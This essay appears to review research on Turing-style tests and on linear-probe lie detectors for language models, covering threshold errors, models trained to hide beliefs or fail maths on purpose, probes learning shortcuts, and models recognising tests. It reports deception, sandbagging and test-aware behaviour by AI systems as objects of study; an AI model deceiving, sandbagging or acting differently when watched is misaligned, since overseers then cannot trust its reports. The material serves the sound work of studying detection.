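UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes LLaMa, which was judged to be human 56% of the time, as "statistically indistinguishable" from the people it competed with. As with claims of parity in speech, this means only that the test didn't detect a difference.

A Finnish study used the same reasoning to set its pass mark. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) decided in advance that ChatGPT 5.2 would pass if judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. Each of 36 judges sent at least three questions to a person and to the model, then gave a final verdict. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

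Under this rule, a machine passes more easily when the study has fewer judges. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, the published mean and standard deviation give a 90% interval for accuracy of about 38% to 65%. The data therefore can't rule out that Finnish judges would do as well against ChatGPT 5.2 as American judges did against GPT-4.5 without a persona, a test the machine clearly failed. Fixing an equivalence margin beforehand would have prevented the claim.

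The judges' reasons are more informative than the verdict. When judges relied on style, they were wrong more often than right, usually because they assumed colloquial Finnish came from a person. Listeners made a similar mistake when they trusted fake voices that had an accent or audible breathing.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested the written counterpart of a voice clone. They used ten years of one researcher's messages to build a system that imitated that person, then asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the two apart in a chat. They chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, judges chose between the system and a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and they chose the system 7 times.

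Speech research lacks tests like this one, in which the judges knew the person. But a score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 43% to 82%. Wellyanto and colleagues say that neither result differs from chance, and they don't claim a pass.

### When programs beat human judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave other judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party test. The original human judges had been right on 54.6% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right on 89.4%. The transcripts therefore contained plenty of evidence that the human judges missed.

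GPTZero was right only 77.4% of the time when it judged one dialogue at a time. Most of the gap between this score and the pairwise score comes from the difference in task. An unbiased judge who is right on 77.4% of single dialogues should be right on about 86% of pairs, for the same reason that listeners do better with two clips than with one.

The judges also failed in different cases. The persona prompt cut Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 95.8% to 59.0% and hardly affected GPTZero. But GPTZero was right on only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, a program so crude that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it every time. GPTZero had learned the statistical patterns of modern language models, which ELIZA doesn't share. Detectors trained on neural speech missed the old synthesiser MaryTTS for a similar reason. The best judges were also newer than the chatbots they judged and may have been trained on their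 output, so the test doesn't show how well they would recognise newer chatbots.

For spoken dialogue, the order was reversed, and the nine AI judges in the test by Li and colleagues averaged only 45% accuracy.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated the evidence in a text from a judge's ability to use it. People and language models wrote answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then judged pairs of answers, one human and one AI-generated. For pairs that included a GPT-5 answer, judges had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.77 when asked to find the AI answer but only 0.27 when asked to find the human one. The two questions are logically equivalent, yet a study that asked only the first could have reported almost three times the sensitivity of a study that asked only the second.

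A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation, typos and length distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time. With GPT-5 as the judge, d′ was about 2. People therefore did poorly more because of their own limits than because the texts were equivalent. The detectable differences had shrunk somewhat since GPT-4, for which the statistical model scored 98.3%.

### Detecting lies by language models

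A language model that gives a false answer may be mistaken, so researchers usually say it lies only if it states something it believes to be false. One kind of lie detector, a linear probe, looks for signs of lying inside the model. As the model writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of one). Researchers record these numbers while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, then find a weighted sum that separates the two. The probe's score for a new answer is the average of this sum over the answer's tokens, and a higher score means a lie is more likely.

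*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examines one of the best-known results, from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the probes in the earlier study caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the study, they got this figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code.

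The code set the threshold so that 1% of tokens scored above it. But the probe flags whole answers, so 1% of answers should have had an average score above it. With this correction, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test instead of 96%. The original threshold was evidently too low and probably flagged more than 1% of honest answers. The area under the curve (AUC) couldn't have revealed the error because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

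Cooney and colleagues also compared lies that models were instructed to tell with lies that they were trained to tell. To study trained lies, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing maths questions written in English. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it accepts.

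| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

On trained lies, both probes ranked answers equally well, with an AUC of 75%, but the probe on the answer itself had a balanced accuracy of 52% and the other had 65%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC allows a balanced accuracy of about 68% at the best threshold. The scores from the probe on the answer itself therefore still contained some useful information, but its threshold was in the wrong place, like that of the speech detector in Zhou and Wang's audit.

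Another language model, which read the suspect model's written reasoning, reached 82% on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that this comparison favours it, because they kept only the cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

### From one kind of lie to another

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects several kinds of lies for testing detectors. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were close to chance on much of it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on other material and tested it on four parts of the collection. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each part and tested it on the other half.

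| Kind of lie | Probe trained elsewhere: AUC | Probe trained elsewhere: lies caught | Probe trained on the same kind: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the model's own identity | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 56% | 10% | 100% |
| Wrong answers to dangerous questions | 31% | 76% | 82% |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 13% | 0% | 95% |

In the third row, the probe flagged 76% of the lies, but that figure is misleading without the AUC. The AUC of 31% is worse than guessing, so the probe must have flagged most of the honest answers too. For the last kind of lie, it almost always scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

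The last column suggests that the lies were mostly different from the training data, not impossible to detect. Müller and colleagues found something similar when they retrained speech detectors on new collections. This result has the same weakness as theirs, since both halves of each part share a format and a probe could have learned accidental cues. The comparison probes also used the model's response to a follow-up question, so the training data wasn't the only difference.

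von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such cues directly. They had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUCs of 86% to 94%. But the instructions alone gave the answer away, because every false answer followed an instruction to play a character.

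When the researchers put both answers after the same character instruction, one probe's AUC fell from 86% to 44%, and the AUC of a version of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 90% to 33%. One likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect obedience to instructions, just as speech detectors had learned to detect silence. In another test, the model had to answer a sum in square brackets, and the researchers supplied a wrong answer in square brackets and a right one in round brackets. Almost every existing probe rated the wrong answer as more truthful.

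von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer. Its AUC was about 98% with the shared instruction. That is encouraging, but they had designed its training around the shortcuts they tested for, and they expect that others remain.

Some signals of lying carry over to new settings. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, but the models were small and had been told to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes built for 16 types of deception, one for each type. Only 8 of the 16 were among the three best probes for their own type, partly because many probes did well on the same types. A language model's lies may therefore have something in common, but a detector's success on instructed lies is weak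 evidence that it would catch lies a model tells without being instructed to.

### A million conversations

Suppose a company runs a lie detector on a million conversations, one in 10,000 of which is deceptive. The detector catches 95% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

correct alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. With the corrected hit rate of 73.2%, there would be 73 correct alarms, and the number of false alarms would stay the same. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.01%. To be confident of that, the company would need to see no false alarms in roughly 30,000 honest conversations.

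The total number of alarms wouldn't reveal the deception either. Even if false alarms are independent, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, so 95 extra alarms wouldn't stand out. The company would have to read the flagged conversations, which is still far less work than reading all one million.

If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each answer instead of each conversation, and errors are independent, ten answers per conversation would raise the number of false alarms to about 96,000. The rate of one in 10,000 is also an assumption, and the true rate could be very different for another model or use.

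### Where the comparison with speech breaks down

A researcher who generates a fake recording knows that it is fake, and the organisers of a Turing test know which partner is the machine. People may disagree about borderline recordings, such as real speech rebuilt by a vocoder, but they can settle these cases by agreeing on a definition and checking how each recording was made. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what a model believes and intends, which no record of how an answer was produced can settle.

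*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three ways a test can wrongly label a model's answer as deceptive. First, the model may give a false answer by reflex, as an opossum plays dead, without modelling anyone's beliefs. Second, it may be playing a part. When a test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president, its answer included stage directions, as if it were writing fiction. Third, the instructions may have changed what the model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

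In another case, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a biological weapon. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often chose a wrong letter and then wrote that it was doing so to disrupt the plan. A test that recorded only the letter would label this as deception, even though the response to the user included the explanation.

Cooney and colleagues used another language model to check the labels for a similar set of questions in *Liars' Bench*. The model's judgments contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. Those judgments could be wrong, but if a third of the supposed lies were honest, a perfect detector would appear to catch only two-thirds of them.

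Better labels require evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues tested their gender-hiding models with French translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and with other indirect questions. In 78% of cases, the better of the two base models used the gender it had been trained to believe. This is good evidence of a belief, but requiring such evidence makes the test circular. Researchers can include only lies they already have some way of exposing, and the most dangerous lies might leave no such evidence.

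Unlike a recording, a model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Smith and colleagues showed Google's models instructions from MASK, a test of honesty, and asked whether they would be likely to see such instructions in real use. The larger, newer models mostly judged them much less plausible than instructions from real users. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have made the models suspicious, so these answers don't prove that the models recognise the test while taking it.

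If a model recognised a test, it could tell obvious lies there and subtler ones in real use, so the test would overstate the detector's hit rate. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has tested this for lie detectors. Forgers can also tune fake speech to evade a detector, but researchers can collect the tuned recordings and test the detector on them.

Lie detection has one advantage over speech detection, because developers can look inside the model as well as at its output. But they have to fit a separate probe to each model, as Cooney and colleagues did for every model they tested, so each new model needs a new detector with its own threshold and untested error rates.

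### A checklist for reports

A report on whether an AI system can deceive people, or whether a detector can catch it, should include:

- the judges and what they knew, because strangers, friends and programs can reach opposite results on the same material;
- the real or honest comparison material and how judges rated it, because "54% judged it human" means little without the figure for real people;
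- both error rates, because a detector that flags everything catches every lie;
- a threshold fixed in advance on other data, because nobody can choose the best one without knowing the answers;
- an equivalence margin for any claim that people can't tell the difference, because a small study can miss a large difference;
- the expected base rate, per conversation or per answer, because it determines how many alarms will be false;
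- results on generators or kinds of lie absent from the training data, because a detector may have learned a shortcut that works only on familiar ones;
- a date after which someone should rerun the test, because a new model or a new detector can reverse the result.
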